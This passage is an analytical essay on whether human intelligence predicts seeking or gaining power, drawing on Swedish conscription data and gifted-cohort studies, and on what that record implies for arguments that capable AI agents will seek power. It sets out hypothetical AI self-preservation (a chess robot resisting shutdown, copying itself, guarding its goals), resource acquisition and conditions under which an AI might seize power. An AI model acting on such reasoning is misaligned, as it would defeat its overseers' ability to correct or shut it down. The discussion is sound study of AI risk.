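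Suppose that a country of 100 million adults has 10,000 powerful posts, and that the ablest 1% hold 2,000 of them. These million people hold 20% of the posts, which is twenty times their share of the population. Anyone who studied the holders would conclude that ability matters a great deal. But someone who followed the ablest from childhood, as SMPY did, would find hardly any of them in power:

$$P(\text{post}\mid\text{able}) = \frac{P(\text{able}\mid\text{post})\,P(\text{post})}{P(\text{able})} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.0001}{0.01} = 0.002$$

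Among the most able 1%, one person in 500 would hold a powerful post, compared with about one in 12,000 among everyone else. Even so, 80% of the people in these posts would come from outside the most able 1%.

Like the counts of SMPY careers, these figures don't show how many people wanted a post. Half a million of the most able people may have competed for posts, or only 4,000.

### Chief executives and politicians who took a test at 18

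Few powerful people have published an IQ score. But for decades Sweden called up nearly every man at about 18 for military service and gave him a cognitive test. Researchers can match the scores with later careers, although the tests leave out women.

*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, uses the intelligence test scores of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978. About 26,000 of them ran a company with at least five employees at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets of more than 10 billion kronor, or $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83% of men, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. Fewer than a fifth of these executives scored in the top 5%.

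The test had nine score bands. The table compares large-company chief executives with all men, using the percentages that Adams and colleagues report.

| Score band | All men | Chief executives of large companies | Executives' share divided by men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 75% | 31% | 0.4 |
| 7 | 13% | 31% | 2.4 |
| 8 or 9 | 12% | 38% | 3.2 |

A man in the top two bands was almost eight times as likely to run a large company as a man in the bottom six. But the figures imply that there were only about 150 such executives, so roughly one in 3,000 men in the top two bands ran a large company. The pattern in Sweden is the same as in the invented country, although ability gives Swedish men a smaller advantage.

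Psychologists had also interviewed each conscript and rated his emotional stability, persistence, initiative and willingness to take responsibility. The median large-company executive scored higher on this rating than 92% of men. Adams and colleagues estimated how well each trait predicted who would run a company of any size, giving the interview rating a weight of 58%, the cognitive test 31% and height 12%. They calculate that an extra centimetre of height was equivalent to about 0.9 IQ points.

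Patel suggested that extreme power might be less closely related to abstract intelligence than to height. Data on Swedish chief executives don't support this, since the median one was taller than 74% of men but had outscored 83% on the test. But Patel was thinking of people like presidents, and no country has enough of them to check.

Politicians had similar scores. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues linked the Swedish tests to records of more than 200,000 candidates for local and national office in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017). Mayors had scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament 0.84, which correspond to IQs of about 110 and 113. Mayors had the same score as the chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees.

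Doctors had higher cognitive scores than any group of politicians or executives, and lawyers and academic social scientists also outscored the mayors and chief executives. Academic economists and political scientists were among the lowest on the military's rating of leadership. The cognitive scores fit LeCun's impression that the cleverest people are not the ones in charge. They are also consistent with a positive link between intelligence and power, because the people in charge still scored well above average. The leadership ratings are not fully independent of the cognitive scores, because the psychologists saw each conscript's score before interviewing him.

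Rich families might give their sons both good test scores and good connections, which would make ability look more useful than it is. To check this, Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their own siblings. The politicians outscored their siblings on cognitive tests by 70% as much as they outscored the population. The fathers of local councillors had earned about as much as other men of their generation. So family background can't explain most of the politicians' advantage, although it may explain more of the chief executives', whose fathers had higher incomes.

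Ability also rose with political rank, from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. But Dal Bó and colleagues note that Swedes commonly consider a mayor more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, so rank in this list is not quite the same as power.

### Are the highest earners the ablest?

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared 59,000 Swedish men's scores on cognitive tests taken at conscription with their later wages, a rough measure of resources. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners had scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income.

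Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* uses a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu to explain how luck could produce this result. In the model, people compete repeatedly, and each success makes the next one more likely. The most skilled people succeed often, but they are rare, and luck can't add much to a record that is already excellent. Moderately skilled people are far more common, so the small share who get an early break and build on it can outnumber the most skilled at the top. An early promotion could work this way, since it gives a manager the experience that the next employer asks for.

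The plateau may be peculiar to the Swedish sample. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), the economist Marko Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts. The Finnish and Swedish curves were nearly identical for the bottom 90% of earners, but above that the Finnish curve became steeper. Among the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% had reached the highest of the nine score bands, and the group averaged the 80th percentile of ability. Men ten percentiles lower in earnings averaged about the 68th.

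Terviö could not explain the difference. He considered whether the two countries separate wages from investment income differently, which would matter most for the rich, and whether future top earners in Sweden had taken the test less seriously. Norway resembles Finland. A later paper by Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), used records of more than 350,000 men in each country and found that ability rose most steeply among the top earners in both. Even in Sweden, Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' pay rose steadily with their cognitive ability, interview rating and height, although these traits explained little of the variation in pay.

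The studies disagree less about how able the top earners are. In Norway and Finland, the top 1% scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings. In Sweden, ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, which is roughly an IQ of 115, a level about one person in six reaches. Almost none of the lowest-scoring men in Norway and Finland were among the top earners, but some high-scoring men had very low earnings. Reasonably high ability therefore seems close to necessary for a very high income, but far from sufficient.

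### What elite schools show about American leaders

The United States has no comparable records, so Wai has used the schools people attended as a substitute. For *The Most Successful and Influential Americans Come from a Surprisingly Narrow Range* (2024), Wai, Anderson and colleagues looked up the education of 26,198 people in 30 groups, including senators, generals, billionaires, federal judges and Nobel laureates. They counted how many had attended one of 34 universities and colleges, out of about 4,000 in the country. Most of the 34 had a typical combined SAT score of at least 1400 out of 1600, and the rest had highly selective law or business schools. Exceptional achievement was strongly associated with attending these schools, especially Harvard.

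This is a much rougher measure than a test score. Half the students at a college with a median of 1400 scored below that, and nobody knows which half a given senator was in. Wai and colleagues concede that the measure is imperfect for individuals but argue that it is more accurate for groups. Averaging reduces random errors but not a bias that affects the whole group, and there are good reasons to expect one. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *In Elite College Admissions, Being Rich Is Its Own Affirmative Action* reports research showing that family wealth itself helps applicants get into elite colleges. Harvard students also gain a famous name and useful friends, so some of their later success may come from Harvard and not from the ability that got them in.

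A comparison with Sweden suggests how large the bias could be. Adams and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Wai that 38.6% of Fortune 500 chief executives had attended a school that probably put them in the top 1% of ability. If so, the top 1% were overrepresented almost fortyfold. In Sweden, where the researchers had actual scores, 17% of large-company chief executives were in the top 4%, so these men were overrepresented about fourfold. Fortune 500 companies are bigger and may choose their chief executives more carefully, and a stricter cutoff usually gives a larger ratio, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

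Still, many powerful Americans went to less selective colleges. According to Education Next's *The Surprising Role of Public Universities in Forging America's Leaders*, graduates of the states' leading public universities outnumber those of elite schools in many positions of power, especially in state government. But those universities have far more graduates, so each graduate of an elite school could still have a much better chance of reaching such a position. The same difference between counting the powerful and calculating a person's chances arises in the invented country.

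### Can a leader be too clever?

If ability helps people gain power, one possible reason the powerful are not cleverer is that followers don't want a leader who is too far above them. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a theory of this kind in 1985. A cleverer person is more likely to be right, which gives a group a reason to follow him, but fewer of its members will understand him. Influence should therefore rise with intelligence up to a point and then fall. Simonton put the peak at about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average, or an IQ of about 118 in a group that averages 100.

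John Antonakis, Robert House and Simonton tested the theory in *Can super smart leaders suffer too much from a good thing?* (2017). They gave an intelligence test to middle managers in multinational companies and collected ratings of how well the managers led. The ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then declined, which is close to what the theory predicts.

This peak has only a weak connection to the IQs of 110 to 115 among Swedish mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Relatively few people have IQs well above 120, so estimates of how leaders fare beyond that point are much less certain than estimates of the rise below it. The managers already had their jobs, and the researchers measured how other people saw them, not whether they rose further. The Swedish evidence also doesn't show a penalty for high ability. Men in the top two score bands were more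 overrepresented among large-company chief executives than men in the band below. The executives' average is modest mainly because far more people have modest ability than high ability.

The theory also implies that the best level of intelligence for a leader depends on the followers. The head of a physics institute could presumably be far cleverer than a mayor and still have followers who understood her arguments. A person with an IQ of 160 might then do best by leading a small group of very able people, which would look to outsiders like a lack of interest in power over the public.

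The evidence on national leaders is more speculative. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018) reports correlations of 0.31 to 0.34 between estimates of American presidents' IQs and historians' ratings of their performance. The correlation was 0.56 for a broader quality Simonton calls intellectual brilliance, which includes curiosity, wide interests and inventiveness. John Quincy Adams had the highest estimated IQ, at least 165, but historians usually rate him only slightly above average. Only eight presidents had IQs estimated directly, from biographers' accounts of how early they developed, and Simonton filled in the rest statistically from other ratings. Historians may also favor presidents who read a lot. These correlations describe how well people performed in an office they had already won.

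The review *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* cites several meta-analyses that found a correlation of around 0.20 between intelligence and leadership in general. With a correlation of that size, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would be the better or more recognised leader about 56% of the time.

### Does power come from intelligence or from trust?

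In his essay, first published in May 2026, Patel gives another explanation of why the powerful are not the cleverest. He argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. He says Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives him a great deal of authority. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning and left out most of what produces power in real life.

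Patel adds that intelligence may benefit groups more than individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with its success. The national correlation is weak evidence that intelligence causes success, since prosperity brings better schools and health, which raise test scores. Trevithick's story is more useful because it shows that the person who creates a powerful technology may not be the one who gains power from it.

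Patel thinks training AI systems to be good at valuable tasks such as coding does little to make them powerful, though he doesn't deny that an AI could seek power. He expects automated companies to win by ordinary competition, without any single AI outthinking everyone else.

His point about authority explains what a president's power consists of, but not why one candidate became president instead of another. A candidate has to persuade a party, win over donors and avoid stupid mistakes for years, and intelligence could help with all of that. The reader on Patel's website, Dwarkesh, who asked about a president with an IQ of 70 made a similar objection, and asked whether Trump would be better at achieving his goals with ten more IQ points. The Swedish weights fit this reader's view that intelligence is one strong input among several. The interview rating counted for almost twice as much as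 the cognitive test, but the test still counted for a lot.

Another reader wrote that Patel's picture of competing groups should not reassure anyone, because AIs can communicate with one another more easily than people can. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that human groups have to combine the physicist's understanding with the politician's feel for people, and that power goes to whoever directs the group. A single AI might have both talents. If that is right, human leaders have modest test scores because people divide this work among themselves, and those scores would be a poor guide to agents that don't need to.

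### Did the powerful want it more, or were they better at getting it?

The overrepresentation of able people in powerful posts is the product of two ratios, one for trying and one for succeeding:

$$\frac{P(\text{post}\mid\text{able})}{P(\text{post}\mid\text{other})} = \frac{P(\text{try}\mid\text{able})}{P(\text{try}\mid\text{other})} \times \frac{P(\text{post}\mid\text{try, able})}{P(\text{post}\mid\text{try, other})}$$

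Men in the top two score bands are almost eight times as likely to run a large Swedish company as men in the bottom six. We can estimate how much of this difference a greater desire for power could explain. Suppose that only the most ambitious 1% of men try to run a large company, and that ambition correlates with ability at 0.06, as in Stanek and Ones's meta-analysis. The abler men would then be about 1.4 times as likely to try, or about 1.8 times if we use the correlation of 0.11 that Stanek and Ones found for dominance. They would still have to be four or five times as likely to succeed once they tried. For ambition to explain the whole difference, its correlation with ability would have to be nearly 0.4.

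This supports the success claim much more than the appetite claim, but the calculation is crude. "Success" here includes every advantage that abler men have, such as a degree, along with any effect of their families. People also tend to try for things they think they can get. A clever student at a good business school may aim for the top because it has become realistic, even if he enjoys authority no more than a less able man does. That would raise the ratio for trying without any difference in appetite, which is close to what the means claim predicts.

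Swedish politics allows a more direct comparison because the records include people who ran for office and lost. On an index of earning power, which takes account of education and type of work, unsuccessful local candidates were 0.19 standard deviations above the population average. Councillors were 0.58 above it, mayors 1.0 and members of parliament 1.4. Leadership ratings followed the same pattern, with unsuccessful candidates close to average. So the people who stood for office differed little from those who didn't, and most of the difference appeared later, in who won and rose to higher office. Parties seem to have done much of this selection, since the candidates they placed at the top of their lists scored higher, on average, than those lower down.

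The comparison is imperfect because earning power correlates at only 0.17 with the cognitive test, and some unsuccessful candidates may have let their party use their names to fill the list, with little hope of a seat. Those who went on to become mayors may also have wanted office more than those who stopped at the first attempt. *Who Becomes a Politician?* reports that even in local parties with almost no chance of winning a paid full-time post, politicians were considerably smarter than their neighbours. Dal Bó and colleagues infer that these people had strong reasons other than money to serve. Those reasons could include a love of influence or concern about the local school, but the records don't show which.

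A lack of desire doesn't explain why most able people never reach the top, either. Adams and colleagues counted about 18,000 men in management who had a better combination of cognitive score, interview rating and height than the median large-company chief executive. There were more than a hundred of these men for every such executive. Some surely preferred a quieter job, but they had chosen careers in which success usually brings more authority. Thousands would probably have accepted the top post if offered it.

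Powerful people probably do want power more than most people do. The interview rating, which was the best predictor of becoming a chief executive, was partly a measure of motivation at 18, because the psychologists looked for willingness to take responsibility, among other things. This makes it harder to separate wanting power from getting it. *Exploring the Curvilinear Effect of Motivation to Lead on Leadership Emergence* also cites several workplace studies in which people who wanted to lead were more likely to emerge as leaders.

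Selection can make intelligence and the desire for power look opposed even when they are not, so this does not show that they are. Teachers' nominations may have distorted the link between ability and ambition in Terman's sample in much the same way. If a party makes someone mayor only when the person's ability and drive add up to a high enough total, the cleverest mayors will tend to be the least driven, even if ability and drive are unrelated in the town as a whole.

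## Does the human record count against the claim that capable agents seek power?

Most of the gifted people in these studies never held much power, and few seem to have minded. This counts against the argument that capable AI agents will seek power only if the argument implies that agents in these people's position would seek it too.

### From a chess robot to a drive for power

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published the first full version of the argument in 2008 and later reduced it to a single case. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess if it is turned off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off, even if nobody has given it a fear of death.

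The same reasoning gives the robot other instrumental goals. It needs computing power, and Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that it could use money for chess books and tutors. Copies of itself in different places would make it harder to destroy, and better software would improve its play. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because it would play less chess if somebody changed that goal to playing draughts. The summary in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) extends this last point to almost all self-improving systems. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", which he defined, in a passage Bostrom quotes, as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". So a capable agent that doesn't seek power isn't a counterexample if something, such as a strict upbringing, has counteracted the tendency.

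Bostrom made the argument more general. Some things, such as staying in existence, raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that they are useful. He allows for exceptions. For example, an agent that nobody trusts may do better by adopting a new final goal of keeping its promises and letting others verify the change.

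None of this settles how much power an agent would seek. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expects a superintelligence to have open-ended preferences that no amount of resources would satisfy, so it would seek all the resources it could get and would rather not share the universe with rivals. Bostrom argued that even a limited goal might lead an AI to keep acquiring resources. An AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring them to check the paperclips again and again, as long as it had nothing better to do.

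In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that power would help with most goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents will pursue power. The strongest, and the one people worry about, is that many agents will pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people try to rule the world, which he attributes partly to their poor chances and partly to most people not finding the prospect attractive.

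### Counting the goals that favour power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give the argument a mathematical basis. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always acts to collect as much reward as possible over time.

The idea is easiest to see with two doors. The left door leads to a single end state, A. The right door leads to a room from which the agent can go on to B, C or D, whichever it likes best. Suppose that we know nothing about the agent's goals, so we draw the value of each end state independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four is then equally likely to be the best, and three of them are behind the right door:

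$$P(\text{right door is best}) = \frac{3}{4}$$

With $n$ end states behind the right door, the probability is $n/(n+1)$, so with 99 of them it is 99%.

Turner and colleagues don't need the values to be drawn at random. An agent that gives A a value of 10 and the other three a value of 0 goes left, but three of the four ways to place the 10 would send it right. They say that "most" reward functions favour one choice over another if, whatever values we start with, at least as many of these rearrangements favour it as oppose it. They prove that, under certain conditions, most reward functions favour the side whose options include a relabelled copy of the options on the other side.

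"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. In a simple example, an agent can go left to a single end state or right to a choice among three. If each end state's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, the single end state is worth 0.5 on average and the best of the three is worth 0.75. Going right therefore gives the agent more power, and it is also the better choice for most goals.

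The single end state could be shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost ends up in one "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents of this kind would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

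Keeping options open is often harmless. The reasoning that predicts agents will do so also implies that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase, because it can't undo the damage. An agent that goes through the door leading to B, C and D still has to settle on one of them. A medical degree leaves many careers open at 25, but by 50 a surgeon has usually chosen one, and we shouldn't expect her to still be collecting options.

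The agent also gives up nothing to reach the options behind the right door, which is rarely true of options in real life. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and going right subtracts 0.25 from whatever the agent gets there. The right door is then the better choice only about half the time. Someone who wants the options that come with a seat in parliament has to give up years of evenings and weekends to get them, so we can't use the theorem to decide whether she should stand for election.

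### What the theorems leave out

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their agent always finds the best possible policy, which trained systems rarely do in complicated environments. They also note that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some rearrangements are more likely than others.

Thorstad's criticism in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) centres on the role of designers. He imagines somebody who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour harming her, and adding more crimes to the list would increase that majority. But a longer list wouldn't make a decent person more likely to commit a crime, because nobody gets their values by randomly rearranging them. The three-in-four result for the two doors has the same weakness, since it describes our ignorance about the agent. We know much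 more about gifted people, who nearly all grew up in human families and tell researchers what they care about.

Thorstad also objects to the claim that an agent will avoid shutdown because shutdown is a single state. Suppose that designers replace that state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could reach by staying out, so most reward functions favour going in. Designers could then make dangerous agents harmless by giving them the option to enter Dreamland. More plausibly, a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same. But then we can't predict much about what an agent will do by counting states, including whether it will avoid shutdown.

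This is a good objection to counting states, but it doesn't apply to the chess robot example. The robot has a reason to avoid being turned off because it can't play chess afterwards, however many states we use to describe being off.

Turner has since stressed that results like his depend on assumptions about an agent's psychology, meaning everything that affects how it chooses its next action. The world determines which plans are available and how much success an agent gives up by sticking to the harmless ones. Whether the agent accepts that loss depends on its psychology. An agent that hates lying and one that hates people will choose different plans from the same list. Turner does not infer from this that advanced AI will be safe.

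The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defends a more modest version of the claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one position allows everything another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position improves an agent's prospects whatever its goals, as extra money might, practically every agent will choose it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover all such choices and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do.

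His proof relies on the difference between agents that are easy to please and agents that are hard to please. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at one in six each. Neither option is more powerful for every agent. An agent that would be happy with three of the four outcomes should take the first, which guarantees a good result, whereas the second gives it only five chances in six. An agent that would be happy with just one outcome should take the second, which gives it one chance in two instead of one in three.

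A tenured post is a bit like the first option, since it protects a professor from unemployment but doesn't put her in charge of much. That kind of power makes sense for someone who would enjoy most of the lives open to her, as many of SMPY's participants apparently would. Someone who could be happy only as prime minister would have to take a bigger risk.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have many rivals, and where seeking power is risky and often rules out a quiet private life. It is more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want such power because it would give them nearly every other option, unless their prospects were already very good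 or getting it required a very great sacrifice.

### When is it worth trying for power?

Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length on the danger of power-seeking AI, thinks people, including himself in earlier work, have relied too loosely on instrumental convergence. He sets out three groups of conditions for an AI to seize power. The agent must make plans, act on them consistently and consider seizing power as one possible plan. It must care about outcomes far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and use it. And it must judge that trying to seize power is better, all things considered, than its best alternative. Carlsmith is writing about illicit power, but his analysis applies equally well to someone deciding whether to run for office.

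Gifted people meet most of these conditions. Anyone who trains for ten years to become a surgeon can make plans and cares about distant outcomes. Some gifted people may never have considered seeking power, and in a survey they would look much like people who had decided against it. For most, though, the uncertain condition is whether seeking power looks worthwhile to them.

According to Carlsmith, whether an agent seeks power depends on how good its prospects are otherwise, how much it values the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how likely it is to succeed and how bad failure would be. He gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name. She might want the money very much and still decide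 to keep her job.

A gifted chemist of 40 who would quite like to run her country's science ministry could still have several reasons not to try. Her chances are poor, since even among Swedish men in the top two score bands only about one in 3,000 ran a large company. She would have to give up most of her research and much of her family life. Rivals and parties with their own candidates would oppose her, and the courts and the press make it dangerous to cheat. She may also have moral objections to some of what politicians do to get ahead. She already has interesting work and a comfortable income, so a ministry may offer little else she wants. Any one of these reasons might be enough to stop her, even if she doesn't dislike power.

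Carlsmith observes that societies rely on a mixture of such restraints, making crime difficult and also teaching children that it is wrong. He doubts that any human deserves to be trusted with unlimited options. The good behaviour of gifted people under these restraints is therefore weak evidence about what they would do without them.

### A threshold for trying

We can put numbers on the chemist's decision. Suppose that her ordinary career is worth 60 to her, power is worth 100 and a failed attempt is worth 40. If her chance of success is $p$, trying pays only if

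$$100p + 40(1-p) > 60, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{60-40}{100-40} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Suppose her talent triples her chance of success, from 1% to 3%. The expected value of trying rises from 40.6 to 41.8, still far below 60, so she stays in her laboratory. If something raised her chance to 50%, the expected value would be 70 and she should try, even though she would want power no more than before.

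The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Ordinary career | Power | Failed attempt | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 100 | 40 | 33% |
| A more satisfying career | 80 | 100 | 40 | 67% |
| Moral objections that cost her 20 whether or not she succeeds | 60 | 80 | 20 | 67% |
| Little to lose by failing | 60 | 100 | 55 | 11% |
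| Little use for power | 60 | 65 | 40 | 80% |

In a large population, a few people will be willing to seek power only if their chance of success is above some level between 1% and 3%, perhaps because they hate their jobs or would lose almost nothing by failing. If greater ability raised their chance from 1% to 3%, those few would try. So when the odds are this poor, the means claim, that more intelligent agents seek power because they see better what it is good for, could be true without a large difference between the gifted and everyone else.

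The calculation changes if success is almost certain. The woman with little use for power would need an 80% chance of success before she tried to get it, but if she were offered it without risk, she should take it, because 65 is more than 60. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument about AI assumes roughly this situation, in which an AI could take over easily and in many different ways. Such an AI could ignore the risk of failure, and if it objected to one method, it could probably find another. Omohundro made a similar point about restraints in *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), where he suggested that a system that feels nauseous at the thought of changing its own code might build other agents to do what it could not. Carlsmith finds it plausible, but not at all obvious, that the first superintelligent AI would be in such a strong position.

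### How probable is the record under each claim?

A finding supports a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of the two probabilities shows how far the finding should change our minds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{record}\mid\text{claim false})}$$

The table applies this to the three claims about intelligence and power. The probabilities are rough guesses, and the last column assumes that each claim starts out as likely to be true as false. The appetite claim is that more intelligent people have a stronger desire for power for its own sake. The table uses a strong version of this claim, in which the correlation between intelligence and the desire for power is at least 0.3.

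| Claim | Probability of the record if true | Probability of the record if false | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong appetite claim | 10% | 60% | 14% |
| Means claim | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| Success claim | 80% | 20% | 80% |

If the strong appetite claim were true, intelligence should correlate more strongly with ambition and dominance than the 0.06 and 0.11 that researchers found. The profoundly gifted should also have reached positions of power more often than the rest of the top 1%. The claim could still be true despite this record, because people who want power have good reason to hide it and no large study has compared intelligence with a direct measure of the power motive. A weak appetite claim, with a correlation of about 0.1, fits the record quite well. LeCun's view that the cleverest people have no wish to dominate fits less well if he means that intelligence reduces the wish,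 since the correlation with dominance is slightly positive.

If the means claim is true, gifted people should collect things that are useful for many purposes and fairly easy for them to get, and seek command only when their plans call for it and their chances are good. That is roughly what they did. But they would probably have collected degrees and good salaries anyway, because schools and employers reward ability and many clever people enjoy studying, so their record is only weak evidence for the means claim. A comparison of people who have the same goal, one that takes a lot of resources, but differ in ability would be better evidence, but almost no such comparisons exist. SMPY's figures on research grants come closest, and they are mixed.

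The evidence is stronger for the success claim, that among people who seek power, gifted people gain more of it. The Swedish records of politicians and chief executives fit this claim well, although schooling and family connections could explain some of the pattern.

Repeating this calculation for every study and multiplying the results would be a mistake, because several of SMPY's papers describe the same people and nearly all the careers in the record took place in the United States or Sweden, where laws and rivals limit what anyone can do with power.

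The instrumental convergence argument depends on something like the means claim, and the success claim makes it more worrying, but the argument does not depend on the appetite claim. LeCun may be largely right about the people he knows, but his observation counts mainly against the appetite claim, which Omohundro and Bostrom never made.

### Does the record undercut the argument?

A critic can make a better case than LeCun's without appealing to appetite. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, and he expects more intelligent agents to be better at seeing what is useful. Terman and SMPY followed thousands of very able people, whose goals ranged from proving theorems to running hospitals, for most of their working lives. The profoundly gifted men were hardly more likely than other men in the top 1% to hold a position of power. Many participants had the money to pursue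 larger aims, and some apparently used it to work less. A defender can reply that these people would have had to give up too much to gain power, but this concedes that the "wide range of situations" excludes the ordinary lives of nearly all the intelligent agents anyone has observed.

The writer Jason Crawford (2023) makes a related objection about machines. He thinks an innocuous goal leads to dangerous power-seeking only if something pushes the agent to optimise to an extreme. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to keep a button pressed, and which builds fortresses and uses up stars to make failure slightly less likely. Nobody needs a button-presser that reliable, and a company that built one would get a terrible return on its money. Crawford expects people to build systems that weigh downsides against benefits. The lives of gifted people show that great ability can go with this kind of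 moderation, but they can't show how often it will in machines, because evolution and upbringing gave these people many competing wants. Someone who also cares about her family and her garden has good reasons to stop working on a project.

The critic's case is strong against the idea that capability alone leads agents to seek great power in everyday circumstances. It is weaker against Omohundro, who expected only a tendency that other things can counteract, and it has little force against anyone who limits the prediction to agents that can gain power easily.

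### Does it support the argument?

Many profoundly gifted people did earn doctorates and high incomes, which are useful for almost any purpose. They must often have started working toward their qualifications before they knew what they would do with them. A good degree keeps more options open, like the door with three end states behind it. If power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, as Turner and colleagues define it, these people sought power and gained far more of it than most.

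However, that definition also makes the finding much less alarming. A chemist who earns a doctorate can do more than before, while her neighbours can do about as much as they could. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would happily accept any toppings another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking anything from the others. Power comes at other people's expense when they want different things and won't give way. Degrees and savings are therefore evidence for the weakest of Thorstad's three claims, that some things help with most goals, and perhaps for the claim that many agents pursue those things. They are hardly evidence that agents will pursue power until they have disempowered everyone else.

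People also seem to neglect one of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, which is protecting their final goals. An agent should normally do this because it is less likely to achieve a goal it has stopped wanting. Bostrom grants that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests this may be because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Studies of how values change with age fit his observation, and there is no sign that gifted people guard their values more carefully than others do.

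### Or does it leave the argument untouched?

Nearly everyone in these studies had little chance of gaining great power and a lot to lose by pursuing it. In that position, someone who would take over the world if it were safe and easy may well become a chemist, and so may someone who would refuse. We therefore can't learn from their careers which kind of person is more common. To find out, we would need to observe very able people who had been offered enormous power at almost no risk. Terman's study and SMPY had no such participants. Heirs to absolute monarchies come closer, but they weren't selected for intelligence.

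If the contented mathematicians are irrelevant because their odds of gaining power were poor, then the argument for power-seeking doesn't apply to an AI either until its odds are good. Defenders of the argument therefore need to explain why an AI's odds would become good. They can't appeal to capability alone, since tripling a small chance of success may still leave it too small to act on.

This defence seems right for an agent close to absolute power, and the human record gives very little reassurance about such an agent. The critic has the better case when an agent has many rivals, works under supervision and would lose a lot by failing. High capability alone is not enough reason to expect that kind of agent to seek power without something else, such as goals that no ordinary success could satisfy, weak moral restraints or an unusually good opportunity.

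## Where does the comparison between gifted humans and trained AI fail?

The gifted people in these studies had desires that came from evolution and upbringing, abilities within the human range, and one life each. AI systems differ in all three respects. Some of these differences make an AI less likely than a gifted person to seek power, and others make it more likely.

### Where the wish to dominate comes from

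In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador gave the evolutionary version of LeCun's argument. They argue that intelligence, like horns, helps an animal survive without making it want to dominate. We tend to assume that intelligence and the drive to dominate go together because our ancestors were often violent primates whose intelligence helped them gain rank and have children. Those wants came from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

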